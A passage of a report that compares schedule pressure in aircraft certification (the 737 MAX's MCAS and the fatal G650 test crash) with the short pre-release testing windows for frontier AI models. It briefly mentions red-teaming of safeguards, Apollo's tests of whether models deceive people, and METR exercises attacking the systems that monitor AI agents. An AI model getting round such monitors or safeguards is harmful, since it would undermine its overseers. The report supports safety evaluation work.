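Suppose a manufacturer applies in January 2020 and expects a certificate in January 2028. If it extends its application, the earliest rules it can use are those of January 2023, so it must meet any relevant standard that the FAA tightened between those dates in 2020 and 2023. If certification slips to January 2029, the earliest date moves to January 2024. A new standard could force the manufacturer to redesign a part and repeat tests, which might cause more delay.

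European law has the same five-year limit for large aeroplanes. According to EASA's guidance, the limit is meant to keep the standards for a new aircraft from becoming outdated. In the United States, section 21.101 sets a matching limit for changes to an existing certificate, so derivatives are limited too. Boeing applied to certify the 777-9 before the aircraft first flew in January 2020, so it must have needed either a longer period from the start or an extension.

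The five-year limit penalises slow manufacturers, but it doesn't shorten the FAA's review. The agency has no duty to approve an aircraft when the five years run out, and a manufacturer that misses the limit may have to meet more requirements than when it started.

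## What has schedule pressure done in aircraft certification?

Investigators have linked schedule pressure to fatal crashes in two aircraft programmes, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Gulfstream G650. Staff on both programmes saw signs of the fault during testing, but colleagues explained them away. More test flying alone would probably not have prevented the crashes, because both companies already had results they had failed to study or act on. Congress has also created schedule pressure by setting a deadline, since removed, for two later versions of the 737 MAX.

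### Competition and cost on the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX 8s crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of the evidence comes from Boeing's emails, minutes and test records, which anyone can check against the staff's account. The staff's conclusions about people's motives depend more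 on judgement.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to the Airbus A320neo. Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010 as a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. Boeing was considering an all-new aircraft to replace the 737, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring, according to press reports that the committee cites, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By the end of August, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, with commitments from five customers for 496 aircraft. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

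The committee found plenty of evidence that Boeing's managers paid close attention to the schedule. They kept a countdown clock in a conference room that showed the days left until the first aircraft powered up and until it first flew. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clock an "excitement generator" and agreed that it also reminded staff of the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

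Boeing also cut testing work. In 2012 it cut 2,000 working hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to the aircraft's electronics haven't broken something that worked before. It considered cutting another 3,000 hours from flight-test support and 8,000 from an engineering simulator. These are hours of testers' work, so a count of flight hours would not have revealed the cuts.

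The FAA decision that could have cost Boeing the most money was whether to require simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Teal told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a design objective. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a synthetic airspeed indicator, a computed check on the aircraft's speed readings, because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require the training.

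The same concern affected how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. They warned in their minutes that stressing its novelty could bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing engineer with authority to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

The committee concluded from this record that cost, schedule and production pressure undermined the aircraft's safety. The minutes are good evidence about cost, since employees wrote down their reason for playing down MCAS. The evidence about schedule is weaker, because the clock and the stock award show that managers cared about dates but not that anyone dropped a test of MCAS to meet one. The most striking testimony about haste comes from Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor who warned in June 2018 that schedule pressure was harming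 quality and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. But he was describing the production line, more than a year after the FAA had certified the 737 MAX 8.

### The late change to MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The original version activated only at high speed, in conditions airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

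Flight testing began in late January 2016. Test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly at lower speeds near a stall, where the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. On 30 March Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before.

Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee suspected that the two decisions were connected but acknowledged it couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated them.

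Flight testing exposed a handling problem before any airline had the aircraft. But after redesigning MCAS, Boeing didn't reassess it or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Boeing still had more than eleven months before the FAA issued the certificate, which was probably enough time for that analysis.

Boeing staff had several warnings about MCAS before then.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
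|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents |
| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time |
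| June 2016 | On a test flight, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft | Colleagues discounted an engineer's concerns about faulty sensor readings |

FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing gave the simulator result to the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing replied that the rules didn't require it to share the documents. Teal said that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know about this result, or that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

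### Boeing's answer and other official reviews

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. In a letter to the committee shortly before publication, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and described it as new. It had also told regulators that MCAS now worked at low speed, and FAA staff had watched the expanded version operate during certification flights. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, had earlier defended leaving MCAS out of the manuals, saying that pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft, not how each system worked.

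The committee accepted that Boeing hadn't concealed MCAS from the FAA altogether, but objected to what Boeing left out and how it described the rest. Other official reviews that the committee cites support this. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS but received it in fragments, through groups that didn't talk to each other. Boeing also hadn't updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version. In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim, so FAA engineers didn't examine it closely.

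After the first crash, the FAA conducted its own review. The draft, dated February 2019, found no breach of the regulations, but noted that Boeing and the agency had relied on assumptions, including some about how fast pilots would react. If the review was right, Boeing could have followed all the rules and still produced an aircraft with this fault. The committee took the finding as evidence that the rules themselves were inadequate.

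### Would more test hours have found the fault?

Additional routine flying would have been a slow way to find the fault in MCAS, because the fault appeared only when a sensor failed. If, hypothetically, a sensor gave a badly wrong reading once in every 100,000 flight hours, even a 4,000-hour test programme would have only about a 4 per cent chance of encountering one. Testers could learn far more in an afternoon by feeding MCAS a false reading in a simulator and watching how pilots coped.

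Boeing had run a test much like that in 2012, more than four years before the aircraft received its certificate. It also had experience with a safer design. The MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls. The wrong assumption about pilots and the failure to pass on information therefore mattered more than the number of hours flown.

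Boeing's testing also missed another fault on the same aircraft. The 737 MAX should have warned pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed. In July 2015 Boeing tested and approved software in which the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. It noticed the error only in August 2017, when airlines were already flying the aircraft. More than 80 per cent of the fleet had no working warning. A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA agreed to delay the correction until 2020, and the committee found that he hadn't informed the agency. A longer test probably wouldn't have caught the error unless someone had also tried the software without the optional display.

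More time for review might have made some difference. An investigator from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that examines transport accidents, found that in January 2017 the FAA rejected a version of the safety analysis for the flight-control computer because it needed corrections, and at the same time handed the final approval to Boeing. The certificate followed two months later. This timing suggests a hurried finish, although the investigator's account, as the committee reports it, doesn't give the FAA's reason for handing over the approval.

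### The Gulfstream G650 at Roswell

The link between schedule and error is easier to trace for the G650, a business jet that Gulfstream had to certify under the same rules as an airliner. On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream crew at Roswell, New Mexico, was testing take-offs with one engine throttled back to simulate a failure. As the aircraft left the ground, its right wing stalled and the wingtip hit the runway. The aircraft slid across the airfield, struck a concrete structure and burned. The two pilots and two flight-test engineers on board died.

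According to the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the G650's crew was trying to reach a take-off speed that the aircraft couldn't achieve. Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off within about 6,000 feet. Lowering V2, the speed an aircraft reaches by the time it is 35 feet up with one engine out, shortens the take-off. Gulfstream chose the lowest V2 that the rules allowed, 1.13 times the stall speed. It then used figures from an older model, the G550, to work backwards from V2 to the speeds at which the pilot should raise the nose and leave the runway.

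In test after test, the G650 was above its target speed when it reached 35 feet. Gulfstream changed how pilots pulled back on the controls rather than questioning the target. In February 2011 a crew found that an abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds worked best, although the rules permitted no more than 75. The best attempt was still about 3 knots too fast, outside the 2-knot tolerance. One engineer doubted that FAA pilots would accept such a difficult technique.

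On the day of the crash, the first take-off of this kind reached 145 knots against a target of 136. The team repeated the take-off to bring the speed down, and the aircraft crashed on that attempt. Gulfstream later recalculated V2 for the same conditions as 150 knots, while the crew had been aiming for 135.

Gulfstream already had data that could have exposed the mistake, because in November 2010 it had measured the lowest speeds at which the G650 could lift off. But the engineer who ran the take-off tests also had to analyse these results and write them up, and he finished a draft only about a week before the crash. The group that calculated the take-off speeds didn't review his draft until a month after the crash. The company had no rule requiring someone to compare the speeds with the data before the later, riskier tests began.

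The aircraft had also stalled twice before in the same way. Each time it rolled about 8 degrees to the right just after lifting off, and the crew recovered.

| Flight | Gulfstream's explanation at the time | Predicted stall angle | Actual stall angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | The pilot raised the nose too far | 12.2° | 11.6° |
| 14 March 2011 | A sideways disturbance, with a stabilising system switched off | at least 13° | 11.0° |
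| 2 April 2011 (crash) | – | 13.1° | 11.2° |

The angle of attack is the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack close to the ground than higher up, and Gulfstream had underestimated the difference. It had set the stall warning to come on at 12.3 degrees in the conditions of the last flight, so the wing stalled before the warning came on.

After the March flight, the pilots at first thought the wing had stalled. A senior test pilot and the engineer in charge then looked at the data and ruled out a stall because the angle of attack had stayed about 1.5 degrees below the predicted stall angle. That prediction was wrong, and the flight was evidence of the error. Gulfstream had analysed similar rolls in depth during earlier programmes, and the NTSB concluded that doing so again could have revealed the error before the crash. The vice president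 in charge of the G650 told investigators that nobody had informed him of either event.

### How the schedule affected the G650 tests

Gulfstream had promised to obtain the certificate by the third quarter of 2011, and its application would reach the five-year limit on 28 September. When development of the aircraft's systems fell behind, the company kept the target date. The lead flight-test engineer had told senior managers that the schedule left no room for anything to go wrong, and they accepted the risk. Another director told the NTSB that management didn't want to extend the schedule because people would then work more slowly.

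In July 2010 the FAA asked Gulfstream to adjust the schedule so that the work could proceed without compromising safety. On 31 March 2011, two days before the crash, it refused a request to split a block of certification flying in two. In its letter, the agency called the schedule overly aggressive and advised the company to prepare for an extension. The FAA had no formal authority over the flights at Roswell because they were development flights.

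From this record, the NTSB inferred that schedule pressure had probably contributed to particular mistakes, such as starting the risky take-offs before the analysis was complete, experimenting with pilots' technique instead of looking for the cause of the high speeds, and accepting simple explanations for the two rolls. It listed both the aggressive schedule and Gulfstream's failure to define people's responsibilities and control risks as contributing factors. It thought a company with stronger procedures could have caught these errors even under pressure. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, called the crash "as much an absence of leadership as it was of lift", according to AVweb's *NTSB: Gulfstream Safety Culture A Factor In G650 Test Crash*.

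Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. It weakened that denial in its own submission, where it conceded that an ambitious schedule might have made staff reluctant to question assumptions or point out odd behaviour by the aircraft. Nobody can prove that the same engineers would have investigated the rolls properly with six more months. But lack of time was probably one reason the analysis was unfinished, since one overworked engineer was writing it while preparing the next tests.

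Gulfstream still got the G650 certified and met its guarantee after slowing down. The company suspended take-off testing until December 2011 and completed it by March 2012. The aircraft achieved the required distance at the higher speeds after Gulfstream increased maximum take-off thrust by 5 per cent and adopted a gentler technique. The FAA certified the G650 in September 2012, about a year later than planned.

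### The crew-alerting deadline

Gulfstream's deadline was an expiry date in the regulations. Boeing later faced a deadline that Congress had written into law for the 737-7 and 737-10, concerning how the cockpit alerts pilots to failures. Since 1982, newly certified aircraft have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots prioritize them. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it asked the FAA for an exception to parts of the rule on crew alerts, arguing that the system would be impractical and expensive to install, and the FAA agreed.

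Under the 2020 law that reformed aircraft certification, the 737-7 and 737-10 would have needed a different alerting system if the FAA had not certified them by a deadline in December 2022. Neither aircraft was ready by then, and Congress removed the deadline. The FAA required changes to the 737-7's alerting system and certified both aircraft in 2026, more than three and a half years after the original deadline.

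The main arguments for and against such a requirement came up in the dispute over the earlier exception. The committee pointed out that a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both 737 MAX crashes. In Indonesia, the crew faced a mass of warnings while MCAS was pushing the nose down. Boeing could counter that adding the system to an old design would be expensive and difficult. Changing the cockpit could also create new training needs for pilots who fly several versions of the 737. Teal had listed the alerting rule among the threats to Boeing's training target as early as 2013.

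The deadline created a problem of its own because the requirement depended on when an aircraft was certified, whereas the usual rules depend on when the manufacturer applies. An aircraft certified in November 2022 could have kept its existing system, while an identical one certified in January 2023 would have needed a new one. That gave Boeing a large incentive to finish by a particular day, and anyone at the FAA who asked for another month of tests would have known that the delay might force Boeing to change the system. Removing the deadline took away that incentive, but it also removed the legal requirement for the new system. Congress could have removed the incentive and kept the requirement by making the new system mandatory regardless of the certification date.

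### Protecting engineers who act for the FAA

A manufacturer's own employees do much of the FAA's checking. The FAA authorises some of Boeing's engineers to approve work on its behalf. Boeing pays these engineers, but they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first. American law now bans interference with such engineers.

Before the reform, many of Boeing's authorised engineers reported pressure. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, with certification of the 737 MAX well under way, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures measure perceptions and include only those who answered, so they can't establish how often managers interfered. But Boeing is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem in its own survey.

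A draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in February 2020 found similar unease. Of those who responded, 49 per cent believed the agency would not address safety concerns, 43 per cent thought it delegated too much certification work to industry, and 34 per cent named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report problems. Both surveys predate the 2020 reform law, so they can't show whether it has improved the conditions it was meant to improve.

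A ban on interference also wouldn't have covered some of what went wrong with MCAS. At least four authorised engineers knew about the test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to react, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. It didn't establish that a manager had ordered them to keep quiet, and it acknowledged that not every failure of this kind broke a rule. An engineer may share an employer's assumptions without anyone applying pressure. For that reason the committee also argued that engineers should have to disclose such test results, whether or not they think the results matter.

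Authorised engineers don't solve Gulfstream's problem either, because its mistakes occurred in development flying, before the FAA's formal role began. After the crash, Gulfstream appointed a safety officer who reported directly to the company's president. It had employed a chief safety officer from 2000 to 2002 but abolished the post because, according to a senior executive, there wasn't enough work. The NTSB recommended an audit by independent experts before the company's next major test programme, in case people had forgotten the lessons by then.

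### What delay costs

Manufacturers have strong financial reasons to hurry. For example, Boeing launched the 777X programme, which includes the 777-9, in 2013 and originally planned to certify the aircraft in 2019. By May 2026 the programme had accumulated about $15.9 billion in charges, according to Aeronautics Magazine's *Boeing 777X Certification Delayed Again* (2026). That is roughly $26 million for each of the 619 or so aircraft on order.

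The total includes the $4.9 billion charge Boeing took when it moved the first delivery to 2027. If that charge reflected a one-year delay, each day would have cost about $13 million. This is only a rough guide, because a charge records expected losses on a programme rather than daily spending.

Boeing added to its costs by building aircraft before the design was final. About 30 finished 777Xs were in storage in April 2026, some for as long as six years, and Boeing expected to spend several years modifying them. The oldest need structural work. Lufthansa and Emirates have refused to take reworked aircraft, according to Aeronautics Magazine, so Boeing plans to deliver newly built ones first.

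A bad design can cost even more. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the two 737 MAX crashes at nearly $19 billion, a figure cited by the committee, and the total was still growing. This was almost 50 times the most that Boeing could have owed Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training. The savings look foolish in hindsight, but managers didn't know both sums when they made their decisions. A delay appears in the accounts within months, but an unexamined fault may take years to cause an accident, or never cause one.

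## How long have frontier models been tested before release?

Outside evaluators have usually had between three working days and three weeks to test a frontier AI model before its release, judging by the available figures for models released from September 2024 to April 2026. The longest access in these figures was METR's four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5. Testing of GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly lasted up to six months. Testing periods were much shorter by September 2024 and have since both lengthened and shortened. The figures cover only some tests, because developers often describe an outside evaluation without giving its dates.

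### The published windows

Developers and evaluators publish testing times in separate system cards and reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), collects them. Chen had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, and he checked and corrected some of it. He advises readers who need verified information to consult the original sources.

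Three of the figures match OpenAI's system cards. The card for o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering, gives 15 days for METR's work, and the GPT-5 card gives three weeks. The GPT-5.5 card lists 2–9 April 2026 as the dates of tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The other test periods in the table come from passages that Chen quotes or summarises.

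| Model | Released | Evaluator | Dates of access or testing | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from Aug 2022 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | Outside groups | – | "A number of weeks" of access |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early Mar to late Jun 2024 | About 10 weeks before release |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 28 Aug to 9 Sep | 12 days' access |
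| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 Sep | 6 days' access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | – | About 1 week's work |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | METR | – | 7 days' access |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | METR | – | 15 days' or 3 weeks' work |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | From 10 Jul | 3 weeks' work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | AISI | From 22 Sep | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | METR | From 4 Nov | 2 weeks' work |
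| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | AISI | From 13 Nov | 8 days' testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | CAISI | – | 1-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | CAISI | – | 1-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | From 24 Jan | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 Apr | 8 days' testing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 Jun 2026 (preview) | METR | – | – |

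A dash marks a missing figure. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people they work for. The date for GPT-5.6 Sol is that of its launch to a limited group of partners, as reported by the trade magazine R&D World.

The lengths in the last column don't all measure the same thing. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days, but its staff may not have worked on all seven. For o3, Chen quotes METR as writing "only three weeks", while OpenAI gave 15 days. The two figures may agree, because three working weeks contain 15 days. If OpenAI was counting calendar days, METR's figure is 40 per cent longer. The one-week windows are similarly ambiguous, since a week of testing can mean seven days or five.

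Chen's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 credits "Stein et al." with the statement that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with the model. The statement appears in a footnote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), and the January 2026 version of that paper lists no author called Stein. The footnote cites Anthropic, so it repeats the developer's disclosure and doesn't independently confirm it. The figure is consistent with the dates, because AISI received its version of the model seven days before release.

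### The Financial Times investigation

On 11 April 2025, five days before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), they said staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* contrasts this with the six months allowed for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be "more cautious, not less".

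Windows Central reports one source's claim that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. None of the testing periods in the table for METR, AISI, CAISI or SecureBio lasted that long. These evaluators didn't necessarily miss something comparable. GPT-4's testers were working with a new kind of model and probably had to invent many of their tests, while evaluators today can start with tests they used on earlier models.

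OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee had criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released, and the company answered that the two were nearly identical.

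The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. These tests can include fine-tuning, which means training a model further on dangerous material to see how much it could help an attacker. OpenAI responded that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

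In these accounts, OpenAI defended the quality of its testing without denying that some testers had only days. Its point about automation is somewhat persuasive. When Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 a few months later, it used automated tools to hold almost a million adversarial conversations with the model, far more than its 70 or so experts could have managed by hand in several weeks. (Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so this was not a fully independent test.) But automation saves the most time on tests that already exist. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more time can design tests for a particular model, then debug them, adapt them and run them again.

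The published testing windows only partly support the newspaper's report. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 fit "just days". Its work on o3 fits less well, because even the shorter figure is 15 days. The eight people may have meant other evaluators or OpenAI's own staff, and because they are unnamed, outsiders can't tell how many of the company's tests they knew about. The evidence for the six months is stronger. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, as Chen quotes it, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the release.

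### Access, working time and release

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR first had access, but METR describes three weeks of work. Of the windows for single evaluators, only this one is long enough to contain the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations, and METR's working time was still shorter than that.

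Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and its second ten days before. According to Chen, it had less time than this for testing. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

An evaluation also has to end early enough for the developer to use the results. METR shared preliminary findings six days before the release of GPT-5 and five days before the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It finished testing o1-preview three days before release. A developer that learned of a serious problem then would have had less than a week to fix it without delaying the release.

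METR pointed out in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card that the risks it was assessing also arise when a developer uses a model internally or when someone steals its weights. Both can happen before outside testing begins, so if METR had found a serious danger of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed.

The GPT-5 card is unusual in giving hours of testers' work, as well as calendar time, for some of the outside testing:

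| GPT-5 test | Calendar time | Hours of testers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 19 biologists looking for ways around the safeguards | 10 days | About 380 |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation, attacking the safeguards | 1 week | 80 |
| All outside red-teaming | – | More than 5,000 |

The biologists had less than 1.5 times as long as FAR.AI but worked almost five times as many hours. Each biologist averaged about 20 hours, or two hours a day. FAR.AI's 80 hours are roughly a working week for two people. OpenAI spread the 5,000 hours over more than 400 testers, who averaged about 12.5 hours each. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours METR worked during its three weeks, so the work could have been done by two people or twenty.

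### Which version the evaluators tested

Evaluators often start on an early checkpoint, as METR did with GPT-4.5 and o3. This lets them begin before the developer has finished the model, but the released model may differ from the checkpoint. OpenAI describes early checkpoints as part of the support it gave outside testers for GPT-5.

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat its evaluations on the final version and report any differences. OpenAI told the Financial Times that checkpoints are nearly identical to final models, which may well be true in most cases. Outsiders can confirm this only by repeating the tests on the final model, so they need either more days before release or to be willing to finish afterwards.

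Testers may receive the most revealing version of a model late. SecureBio's results for GPT-5 label the ordinary version "July 13" and the helpful-only version, which had no training to refuse dangerous requests, "July 26". If these labels are checkpoint dates, SecureBio had at most twelve days with the helpful-only version before release. The ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests, so only the helpful-only version could show what the model was capable of in those tests.

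METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, according to its evaluation summary (METR, 2026). This was better access than it had for GPT-4.5, when it tested only an earlier checkpoint. But the summary doesn't include when access began or how long the work took, so it's unclear from the summary whether METR also had more time.

### Missing windows

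Many evaluations have no published testing period. METR's list of its model evaluations includes ten that it carried out with developers between March 2023 and November 2025. Chen gives the length of METR's work for six of them. System cards can also give dates for some tests and not others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives exact dates for SecureBio's testing, but none in its accounts of the capability tests by CAISI, AISI and the security company Irregular.

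These gaps could bias the record in either direction. The published windows may be longer than is typical, because a developer that allowed a long evaluation has a reason to advertise it. They may instead be shorter, because an evaluator that had too little time has a reason to mention it as a caveat, as METR did when it wrote of "only" three weeks.

Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's summary. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says it didn't change any of its conclusions because of the review, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. There is no sign that OpenAI removed the dates from the summary, but an evaluator that needs a developer's approval to publish can't promise readers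 a complete account.

Chen's compilation stops in April 2026, before the strongest models of the year came out, so its table has no testing windows for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Mythos and Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, although their developers may have published some. METR's *Updates*, a list of publications whose latest entry is dated 5 November 2026, includes a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It has no such entry for GPT-6 Astra or any Gemini model. The missing entries are only weak evidence that METR didn't test them, because its findings on Mythos and Fable 5.1 appeared in Anthropic's system card without a separate entry on the list.

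Some outside testing is no longer tied to a model's release. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with Redwood Research. It also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and published the reviews in October and November. A table of pre-release testing windows omits this work, so it will understate how much time evaluators now spend on a developer's systems.

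A developer's own testing can also start earlier. OpenAI ran automated evaluations of o3 and o4-mini throughout training, then ran a final set on the versions it was considering for release. METR's 15 days were only part of the testing those models received. OpenAI doesn't give the dates of its own evaluations, so it's unclear from them whether testing as a whole has become shorter.

The release date has also become harder to define. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview in June and more widely in July. METR published its summary of the model on the day of the preview, while OpenAI promised a fuller set of evaluation results for the wider launch. METR's testing window is therefore shorter if measured to the preview than if measured to the wider launch.

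### Has testing become shorter?

Testing time fell after GPT-4, but by less than the usual comparison suggests. That comparison sets the whole six-month testing campaign for GPT-4, which involved many testers, against the seven days that one evaluator had access to one checkpoint of GPT-4.5.

GPT-4o is a better comparison for GPT-4. Outside red-teamers had versions of it for about ten weeks before its release in May 2024, although Chen infers this from the campaign's dates and individual testers may have had less time. A fall from six months to ten weeks is still large. The comparison can't be extended to 2025 because OpenAI doesn't give start and end dates for the whole of GPT-5's outside red-teaming.

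A steady decline should show up most clearly in repeated tests by the same evaluator for the same developer. METR's work with OpenAI offers the longest series:

| Model | Released | METR's window |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 6 and 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 2 weeks |

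METR's testing window roughly tripled between February and August 2025. The Financial Times published its investigation in the middle of that period, so its report of shrinking tests may have been accurate for the earlier months but not the later ones. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the greater access OpenAI gave for GPT-5, along with better evaluation methods, had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. More time helped, but so did OpenAI's answers to METR's questions about how it had trained the model and METR's access to some of the model's reasoning.

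Charnock and colleagues likewise count longer time frames among the recent improvements in access, but conclude that evaluators still get days rather than weeks. Their conclusion fits the Anthropic evaluations in the table better than it fits METR's later work for OpenAI.

AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. It had no window for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from AISI until release. This apparent decline rests on only four models from one developer. CAISI, by contrast, had a one-week window for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic also did not always allow less time than OpenAI. In February 2025 METR spent about a week on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had GPT-4.5 for seven days.

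Most models released after GPT-5 had shorter testing windows than it did. One possible explanation other than schedule pressure is that several of them were updates. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and an evaluator that has just tested one version can reuse much of its work on the next. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the most basic level of access might be suitable for a minor update, much as a derivative aircraft doesn't need a completely new certificate.

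A model's version number is a poor guide to how much it has changed. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had never completed it. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

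## What can an AI evaluation achieve in a week, a month or longer?

In a week, an outside evaluator can usually run its existing tests on a new AI model and check the most suspicious results. In a month, it can change its methods and try again several times. Some questions take longer to answer, such as whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work. Others depend less on time than on access to a developer's internal systems.

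### The steps of an evaluation

One of METR's standard measurements is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff measure it.

METR's evaluators start by getting stable access to the model. If the model is unreleased, they set up access controls and fix problems with an unfamiliar API, the interface through which their software sends requests to the model. They also need a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps.

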